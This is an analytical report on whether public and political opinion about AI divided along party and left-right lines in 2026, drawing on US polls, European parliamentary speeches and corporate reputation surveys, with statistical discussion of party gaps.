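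Ideology seems to have had less influence in the United States than in Germany on whether people wanted AI to promote positive values, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude the opposite from their figures. Their scale runs from left to right, and the coefficient was 0.15 higher in the United States than in Germany. Since the coefficient for both countries together was −0.03, the German one must have been roughly −0.1 and the American one close to zero. On these figures, the left was keener than the right in Germany.

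The study also shows that party gaps are hard to compare across countries. About 47% of the Americans leaned towards the Democrats, while 15% of the Germans leaned towards the Greens. The German gap is therefore between a fairly distinctive minority and supporters of every other party, including other parties of the left. Germans also placed themselves closer to the middle of the left-right scale, with a standard deviation of 1.15 compared with 1.86 for Americans, so the correlation would be weaker in Germany even if each step to the right changed opinion by the same amount in both countries.

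### What parties say

Politicians are easier to compare because parliaments publish their speeches. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used a language model to find 5,317 that connected AI or automation with work, and to classify each as describing a threat, an opportunity or both. Its output mostly matched the judgements of human coders.

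Among speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten from the radical left (parties such as Germany's Die Linke) described AI as a threat to work, and fewer than a third mentioned opportunities. Conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right mentioned opportunities in 80% to 86% of their speeches and threats in about a third. Greens mentioned threats more often than opportunities, and social democrats mentioned the two about equally often.

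The parties' proposals followed a similar order. The radical left mostly wanted to regulate or restrict AI, Greens were evenly split between restricting and promoting it, and every other party family, including the social democrats, mostly wanted to promote it. But some of this regulation had little to do with danger. The largest topic, at 36%, was protecting copyright, creative work and the media.

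The radical right's optimism about AI is the most surprising result. Earlier research has repeatedly linked exposure to automation with support for radical-right parties, so we might expect their leaders to warn about AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that national strength and the fear of falling behind suit these parties better as themes than workplace regulation. Republicans who talk about beating China make much the same argument.

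Governing parties were also more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity, and less likely to favour restricting it, after allowing for party family, country and year. A party could therefore change what it says about AI when it enters or leaves government, even if its ideology stays the same.

Parties divided in a similar way before the 2024 European Parliament elections. CAIS's *New Issue, Old Topics?* (2025), a study by Anne Goldmann and Kristina Weissenbach, examined the programmes of European parties and of national parties in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Poland. Parties on the left concentrated on regulation and social effects, while parties on the right concentrated on economic opportunities. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found the same contrast in Germany, where the Social Democrats linked AI to workers' rights and the Christian Democrats treated digital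 policy as a matter of economics and security.

But AI was not a prominent issue in the 2024 campaign, and the parties broadly agreed on principles such as transparency and keeping AI centred on people. The European Parliament's discussion of AI also changed little from 2020 to 2024, according to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), even though ChatGPT was released and the EU passed its AI Act in that period.

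*Political Ideology, Artificial Intelligence (AI), and Labor Markets* (Hunter, 2026) examines how party members in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, see AI's effects on jobs, rules to protect workers, and training. Chueri and Törnberg cite it to support their expectation that the left would emphasize threats to workers and the right productivity.

### Are politicians more divided than voters?

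Politicians are probably more divided than the public on AI and work. The radical left and the parties of the right were more than 50 points apart in how often their speakers described a threat, while the most left-wing and most right-wing thirds of the British public were 9 points apart in their concern about mental health chatbots. Carmines and Stimson would expect leaders to divide over an issue before voters do.

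The comparison exaggerates the difference, though. Few politicians speak about AI and work, and those who do probably have stronger views than their colleagues. Speakers also choose what to mention, whereas a survey asks everyone the same question. A conservative who gives a speech about productivity might still tell a pollster that AI threatens jobs. Left and right have argued about jobs for more than a century, so speeches about AI in medicine or war might show smaller differences.

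The sharpest division is also between party families of very different sizes. Suppose a radical-left party has 8% of the voters, and 90% of them see AI as a threat, compared with 50% of everyone else. The gap is 40 points, but phi is only 0.22 because so few people vote for the party. Between two parties of equal size, the same percentages would give a phi of 0.44. In a country with many parties, one party can take up AI as a cause and persuade nearly all its supporters while the public as a whole remains weakly divided.

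"Left" and "right" are broader labels in countries with many parties. A European on the left may vote for social democrats who want to promote AI or for a radical-left party that wants to restrict it. On the right, liberals and the radical right both welcome AI, though they disagree about immigration and the EU. A single left-right scale hides these differences. In a two-party system, voters with such different views have to form coalitions within the same party.

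### American parties or AI itself?

British voters on the left and right supported AI regulation equally, even though Britain has different parties and a different leader. This counts against explanations that rely on Trump's inconsistency or the particular groups in the Republican and Democratic coalitions. Those factors may still explain why the link is weak in the United States, but the link can also be weak without them.

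Mixed signals from leaders also seem insufficient as a general explanation, because European parties have sent fairly recognizable signals, with the left stressing regulation and the right stressing growth. But few voters have probably heard them. Speeches connecting AI with work made up only about 0.6% of all parliamentary speeches in early 2026, up from 0.2% in 2023, and Battiston and colleagues found that parties in both Europe and the United States said little about AI in their platforms or on social media. In Zaller's model, a clear signal has no effect on people who don't receive it. The evidence from abroad therefore makes low salience a more plausible cause, and suggests that salience and elite cues work together.

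The coalition explanation still holds in a more general form. The radical left has come closest to adopting the cause, but the larger left-wing parties have not joined it in trying to restrict AI. They may have trouble finding a group that wants restrictions. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of Western Europe, reports that workers who are highly exposed to AI tend to expect better pay and job prospects from it. It argues that exposure is therefore more likely to weaken support for redistribution than to strengthen it. Unions also find it harder to organize workers who expect to gain than workers who have already lost something.

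The explanation that arguments about AI risk appeal to both left and right also gains some support, because both sides prefer safety to innovation in the seven-country sample as a whole. But this preference was weak or absent in India and China, so it can't come from the nature of AI alone. European politicians have also easily fitted AI into the old argument over whether to put protecting workers or economic growth first, so although the arguments about AI make a left-right divide avoidable, they don't prevent one.

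A better test of salience would compare countries where politicians often talk about AI with countries where they rarely do. Taiwan and Singapore had the highest shares of parliamentary speeches about AI and work. If attention turns party positions into public divisions, voters in Taiwan, where elections are highly competitive, should be among the first to divide.

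## Did views on AI begin to divide by party in 2026?

Several polls in 2026 found Democrats and Republicans more than 20 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast, how serious its risks are, and whether government should do more to regulate it. But the parties' views on AI's expected overall effect on the country remained close, and they had already disagreed about regulation in 2023.

Few pollsters asked the same question more than once and published the answers by party, so there is much better evidence on how wide the gaps were than on whether they were growing. The clearest changes since 2024 are in how much people trust the government and AI companies.

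### How far apart the parties were

In late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, according to Labow. That month, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A May poll by YouGov (2026) found smaller gaps between the parties on the pace of AI development and on long-term pessimism.

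The table adds results from the March Quinnipiac University Poll and the summer wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center panel. Phi is calculated as if the parties were equal in size.

| Attitude | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Phi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac, March | 49% | 28% | +21 | 0.22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | +24 | 0.24 |
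| Pessimistic about AI's long-term effects on society | YouGov, May | 59% | 46% | +13 | 0.13 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac, March | 59% | 52% | +7 | 0.07 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | Annenberg, June–July | 41% | 36% | +5 | 0.05 |
| AI is developing too fast | YouGov, May | 77% | 68% | +9 | 0.10 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | +22 | 0.23 |
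| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac, March | 88% | 59% | +29 | 0.33 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, June–July | 80% | 58% | +22 | 0.24 |
| Oppose a data centre in their area | Quinnipiac, March | 78% | 56% | +22 | 0.23 |
| Oppose a data centre in their area | Annenberg, June–July | 69% | 54% | +15 | 0.15 |
| Oppose the military using AI to select targets | Quinnipiac, March | 72% | 27% | +45 | 0.45 |

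AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults, Quinnipiac 1,397 and Annenberg 1,320, with margins of error of about 3 points for the full samples. The margin on a party gap is much larger because each party is only part of the sample: roughly 6 points for AP-NORC, 7 for Annenberg and 9 for Quinnipiac. The gaps of 5 and 7 points on AI's overall impact and on daily life could be due to chance, but the gaps above 20 points are too large to be explained that way.

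The NBC News poll of registered voters from late February and early March also found a wide gap between the parties in general feelings about AI. According to The Greek Courier (2026), a blog, 56% of Democrats, 48% of independents and 33% of Republicans viewed AI negatively. Republicans were as likely to view it positively as negatively.

Even where the gaps were larger, majorities of both parties wanted more regulation and opposed a local data centre. A Marquette University Law School survey in April found majorities of both parties sceptical of AI and data centres. A source in Wisconsin Public Radio's *Latest Marquette Poll Finds Deep Skepticism of Data Centers and AI* (2026) called this "pretty much bipartisan skepticism".

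Quinnipiac's gap on regulation is the largest in the table apart from the one on military targeting. By the tetrachoric method, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.54, similar to the one Abramowitz found between ideology and views on gun control. Annenberg found a gap of 24 points, compared with Quinnipiac's 29, on nearly the same question at about the same time. This could be because Annenberg counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it, while Quinnipiac lists independents separately, and people with weak party ties tend to disagree less.

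The parties' disagreement over using AI for military targeting probably has more to do with the military than with AI. Democratic and Republican state legislators were 36 points apart on autonomous weapons in 2021, before most politicians had said anything about AI. Quinnipiac also found that 60% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans opposed the military using AI for surveillance.

The size of the partisan gap in concern about AI depends on which answers are counted. In Quinnipiac's poll, Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to be very concerned, but only 11 points more likely (89% to 78%) to be at least somewhat concerned. The second gap is smaller because large majorities of both parties were at least somewhat concerned. If concern follows a bell curve in each party, the average Democrat was about half a standard deviation more concerned than the average Republican by either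 measure.

Independents don't always fall between the parties, as they would if concern rose steadily from right to left. In Annenberg's summer survey, 46% of independents expected AI to harm the country, a higher share than in either party, though the sample included only 157 independents. In an April Fox News poll, 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI. Many independents distrust institutions in general, which may make them wary of AI for reasons unrelated to left and right.

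### Party compared with age and AI use

In Annenberg's summer survey, the share of people who expected AI to harm the country varied little by party and more by age and AI use. Among adults under 30, 47% expected harm, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The gap between non-users and heavy users was wider, at 25 points.

Comparing the most extreme groups exaggerates the effect of age and AI use, because most people are in between. Cramér's V avoids this by extending phi to any number of groups. Let p be the overall share giving an answer, pᵢ the share in group i, and wᵢ that group's share of the population:

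V² = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)² / (p(1 − p))

With two groups, V is the same as phi. These estimates use Annenberg's percentages and approximate population shares for each age group:

| Answer, June–July 2026 | Party | AI use | Age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Oppose a data centre in their area | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

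In a sample of this size, values below about 0.1 are hard to distinguish from chance. People's experience of AI, including how often they used it, was related to whether they expected it to do harm, but had little to do with what they wanted government to do about it. Party was related to people's views on regulation, but had little to do with whether they expected harm.

Views in the NBC poll also differed by age and gender about as much as by party. The percentage of positive views minus the percentage of negative views was −36 among Democrats and 0 among Republicans, compared with −41 among women under 50 and +2 among men over 50.

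### Were the gaps growing?

The best evidence of change during 2026 comes from the two waves of the Annenberg panel.

| Answer | Democrats, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, spring | Republicans, summer | Gap, spring | Gap, summer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% | +24 | +22 |
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% | +7 | +5 |
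| Oppose a data centre in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% | +18 | +15 |
| Strongly oppose a data centre in their area | 37% | 54% | 24% | 36% | +13 | +18 |

Over four months, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans. Public opinion changed considerably without dividing by party. Strong opposition rose faster among Democrats, however, so the gap between the parties may have widened in strength of feeling while it narrowed in overall opposition. Neither change in the gap is large enough to rule out chance.

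Differences in education could also widen a party gap on data centres, even with little political influence. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*, opposition rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in 2026. It rose by 27 points among people with postgraduate degrees, to 79%, but by only 9 points among those with a high school education, to 37%. If opposition rose 18 points more among all graduates than among everyone else, and the share of graduates was 27 points higher among Democrats, as in Gallup's panel of workers, the party gap would grow by about 5 points. But Quinnipiac found almost no difference by education in March, with 67% of graduates and 64% of non-graduates opposed, so Emerson's result needs confirmation.

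Quinnipiac had asked several of its questions nearly a year earlier, in an April 2025 poll of 1,562 adults (Quinnipiac University, 2025).

| Answer | Democrats, 2025 | Republicans, 2025 | Gap, 2025 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2026 | Gap, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 83% | 57% | +26 | 88% | 59% | +29 |
| Businesses are not open enough about their use of AI | 81% | 69% | +12 | 84% | 67% | +17 |
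| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 65% | 51% | +14 | 78% | 61% | +17 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 50% | 46% | +4 | 59% | 52% | +7 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 60% | 53% | +7 | 70% | 61% | +9 |
| The people leading AI development don't represent my interests | 37% | 29% | +8 | 54% | 35% | +19 |
| Concerned that AI may make my own job obsolete (workers only) | 31% | 16% | +15 | 24% | 26% | −2 |

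Six of the seven gaps grew, by an average of 4.5 points. The margin of error on each change is about 12 points, so none of the six is convincing alone. Together they are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same people answered all the questions in each poll. If either poll happened to reach unusually relaxed or worried Republicans, most of its answers would be affected at once.

Most of the growth in the partisan gap on jobs and daily life came from Democrats becoming pessimistic slightly faster than Republicans. But on the question about who leads AI development, Democrats moved by 17 points and Republicans by 6, which suggests that Democrats were reacting to the people in charge of AI as well as to the technology.

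Workers' worries about their own jobs moved in the opposite direction, by somewhat more than chance would usually produce. But in the same spring, Annenberg found Democrats more worried than Republicans about losing work to AI. Small samples of workers may explain why the results conflict.

Little evidence connects these results to Pew Research Center's long series on whether people are more concerned than excited about AI. Pew found the parties level on this question in June 2025. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be very concerned and less likely to be excited (31% to 38%). Pew's question would probably have shown more concern among Democrats than Republicans by then, unless the two polls reached different kinds of partisans.

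Pew repeated its question in June 2026, surveying 3,488 people with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks down the answers by age but not by party. Nationally, 52% were mostly concerned, a figure that could arise whether or not the parties differed. For example, it could reflect 52% of each party, or 60% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans.

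The age figures make it less likely that rising concern among young adults explains a growing party gap. Concern among adults under 30 rose from 47% to 55% in a year, and young adults lean Democratic. But even if the share of Democrats who are under 30 were 10 points higher than the share of Republicans who are, this 8-point rise would add less than 1 point to the party gap.

In 2025, AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago found a 13-point gap between the parties in concern about AI's environmental impact. By September 2026, concern had risen, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) presented it as common ground. The same 2025 poll also found that 37% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans thought AI would do more to hurt than help the environment. A year later, Annenberg found a 21-point gap on environmental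 harm, but it asked a different question, so the increase from 9 points may not reflect a growing divide.

There is less evidence after September. In November, CBS News found that big majorities of voters opposed data centres in their community. This was a single poll of people who voted, so it can't show whether the parties were moving apart. No national poll appears to have asked the same question about AI both before the autumn and in November and reported the results by party.

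### Trust in the government and in AI companies

The clearest reversal was in confidence that the government could regulate AI. The table gives the shares with little or no confidence, as reported in Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The second survey ran from 17 to 23 February 2026.

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2024 | Gap, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2026 | Gap, 2026 |
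| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 70% | −16 | 74% | 61% | +13 |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 60% | −1 | 65% | 53% | +12 |

The party gap in trust in government to regulate AI shifted by 29 points after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden. Most of the change probably came quickly, since Republicans already trusted the United States to regulate AI more than Democrats did in March 2025, two months after the inauguration.

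This is hard to see in the national figure, which rose only from 62% to 67%. Fox News polls also found that confidence in federal regulation of AI barely changed, falling from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Other surveys suggest that the reversal reflects trust in government more generally. Marquette University (2026) found in June that partisans' trust in the federal government changes sharply depending on which party is in the White House. AI companies were also among the institutions people had the least confidence in. In a CBS News poll, two-thirds of Americans doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately. Most Democrats and independents shared this doubt, while Republicans were divided.

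Averaging the two readings separates any lasting gap between the parties from the effect of the presidency. This assumes that holding the White House changes the gap by the same amount whichever party holds it, and that nothing else changed. For confidence in the government, the lasting gap is (−16 + 13) / 2 = −1.5 points, and the presidency moves the measured gap by 14.5 points in either direction. For companies, the lasting gap is 5.5 points, and the presidency moves the measured gap by 6.5.

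On these assumptions, almost all of the 2026 gap in confidence in government regulation was due to who was president, while nearly half of the gap in confidence in companies would have existed whoever was president. The second assumption is doubtful, because AI and the companies that make it changed a lot between 2024 and 2026.

Ratings of individual companies changed in the same direction. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok.

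The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) reports that the average party difference among the ten highest-rated companies fell from 2.55 points to 2.3, so people were not simply dividing by party over companies of all kinds that year.

These ratings are less precise than the size of the survey suggests. According to Axios's (2026) statement of methods, the survey included 18,523 people between 13 February and 3 March. Each person rated only three companies, so each company received about 325 ratings. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points, the margin of error on a company's party gap is around 5 points. The change for OpenAI is large enough to stand out, but small changes for other companies may not be.

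In 2026 Harris also changed how it calculates the scores, adding a measure of relevance and dropping measures of growth, innovation, values and good causes. The new method changed overall scores by only 0.1 points on average, but it could have had a larger effect on party gaps, because Republicans and Democrats might well disagree about a technology company's values.

Anthropic is an exception, with a party gap of 1 point. It had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If partisans judged AI companies mainly by how well they got on with Trump, Democrats should have rated Anthropic much higher than Republicans did. But some respondents may not have heard about the dispute when they gave their ratings. The small gap may mean only that Anthropic had avoided the association with Trump that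 hurt other AI companies among Democrats.

In separate Harris surveys in April and May, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. These figures are hard to reconcile with the growing pessimism that Quinnipiac found in both parties. People are often poor judges of how their opinions have changed, and some may have meant that they had begun to find AI useful. The parties were again fairly close on personal effects, with 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expecting AI to harm their career opportunities and wages.

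### Sorting, the White House or the wording?

If voters were dividing by party over AI in a lasting way, party gaps should appear even on questions that mention neither government nor companies. The gaps should also keep growing as people learn their party's position, and persist after a change of president. Republicans who want more regulation should gradually change their minds or leave the party.

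YouGov's question about the seriousness of AI's risks is the best evidence for this view, because it asks about danger without asking people to judge anyone in power. Quinnipiac's small increases across six questions also fit. The Annenberg panel does not fit, because the share of Republicans saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 5 points between its two waves. That increase may be chance, but there is no sign of Republicans learning to oppose regulation.

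If the gaps are instead a reaction to who holds the White House, the largest changes should come on questions about the government and anyone associated with the president, and soon after an election. The gaps should also reverse if a Democrat becomes president. Pew's results on confidence in government match the first two predictions closely. *Trump and AI* reports a poll in which the same voters were 7 points apart on whether to put safety first but 36 points apart on whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI policy.

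Which party holds the White House could also affect answers about regulation, since "the government has done too little" can be a complaint about Trump. If this effect were as large as it seems to be for confidence in government, Annenberg's 22-point gap would be about 7 points without it. Under a Democratic president, Republicans would be about 7 points *more* likely than Democrats to say the government had done too little.

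The 2023 polls make such a complete reversal hard to believe. With Biden in office, Democrats were 30 points more likely than Republicans to support regulating AI the way the FDA regulates drugs. That question was about a proposed policy, while Annenberg's was about the government's record. Democrats probably want more regulation whoever is president, and are more dissatisfied with the existing amount when the president is a Republican. If so, the effect of who is president would add to an older disagreement about the size of government.

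The White House explanation also fits poorly with answers to questions about AI's effects. By the summer, Trump had been in office for about a year and a half and was defending the industry, yet the parties were only 5 points apart on whether AI would harm the country. Partisans' feelings about the president had mostly not carried over to their forecasts.

The remaining explanation is that the partisan gap depends on how a question is worded. If wording accounts for most of the variation, the gap should differ widely between questions asked at the same time and change little when a pollster repeats a question. Annenberg's results show both patterns. Wording can also hide an existing disagreement. *Common Ground 2026* (Voice of the People, 2026) found that large majorities of both parties in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts supported a federal agency to monitor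 and regulate AI. In 2023, polls that compared such an agency to the FDA found the parties far apart.

Cousens and colleagues found bipartisan support in December 2025 for more regulation of AI "to limit its potential negative impact on society". This wording gives people in both parties the same reason to agree.

However, question wording can't easily explain why the party gap on the pace of AI development grew from 9 to 22 points. YouGov's May poll and AP-NORC's September poll both let people say that AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. Nearly all of the increase came from Republicans, whose share answering "too fast" fell from 68% to 54%, while the share of Democrats barely changed, from 77% to 76%.

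A 13-point increase is probably too large to be sampling error alone. Republicans may have become more comfortable with the pace of AI as Trump defended data centres during the campaign. But YouGov's panel is made up of people who signed up for surveys, while NORC selects its panel at random, and this difference could explain some of the increase. Different definitions of a Republican could also contribute. If YouGov or AP-NORC repeated its own question, the result would be better evidence of a change than another comparison between the two.

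The 2026 polls suggest an old partisan gap on regulation, a newer gap in trust that depends heavily on which party holds the presidency, and perhaps a modest increase in the gap on concern. They do not show that most voters had come to see the danger of AI as a partisan matter.

### Party or ideology?

None of these 2026 results separates the effect of being a Democrat from the effect of being a liberal. Annenberg breaks down its answers by party, age and AI use, and Quinnipiac by party and several demographic groups, but neither does so by ideology.

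A Fox News poll from December 2025 found that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid advancement. Liberals and Democrats were more likely to want a slower pace, while conservatives and Republicans were more likely to want rapid advancement. But most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so these results can't show whether party or ideology accounts for the difference.

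The gap between liberals and conservatives could differ substantially from the gap between the parties. If opinion on regulation depended only on ideology, with moderates halfway between liberals and conservatives, Annenberg's 22-point party gap and the mix of ideologies that Gallup found in each party would imply that liberals and conservatives were about 35 points apart. Liberal and moderate Democrats would give the same answers if opinion depended only on party.

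Comparing moderates across parties is a way to separate the effects of ideology and party. Moderate Democrats and moderate Republicans should agree about regulation if only ideology matters, but should be 22 points apart if only party matters. With Gallup's proportions, a survey the size of Annenberg's would include about 206 moderate Democrats and 103 moderate Republicans, enough for a better than 80% chance of detecting a 22-point gap. Adding one question about ideology to the next wave could therefore provide a useful first test.
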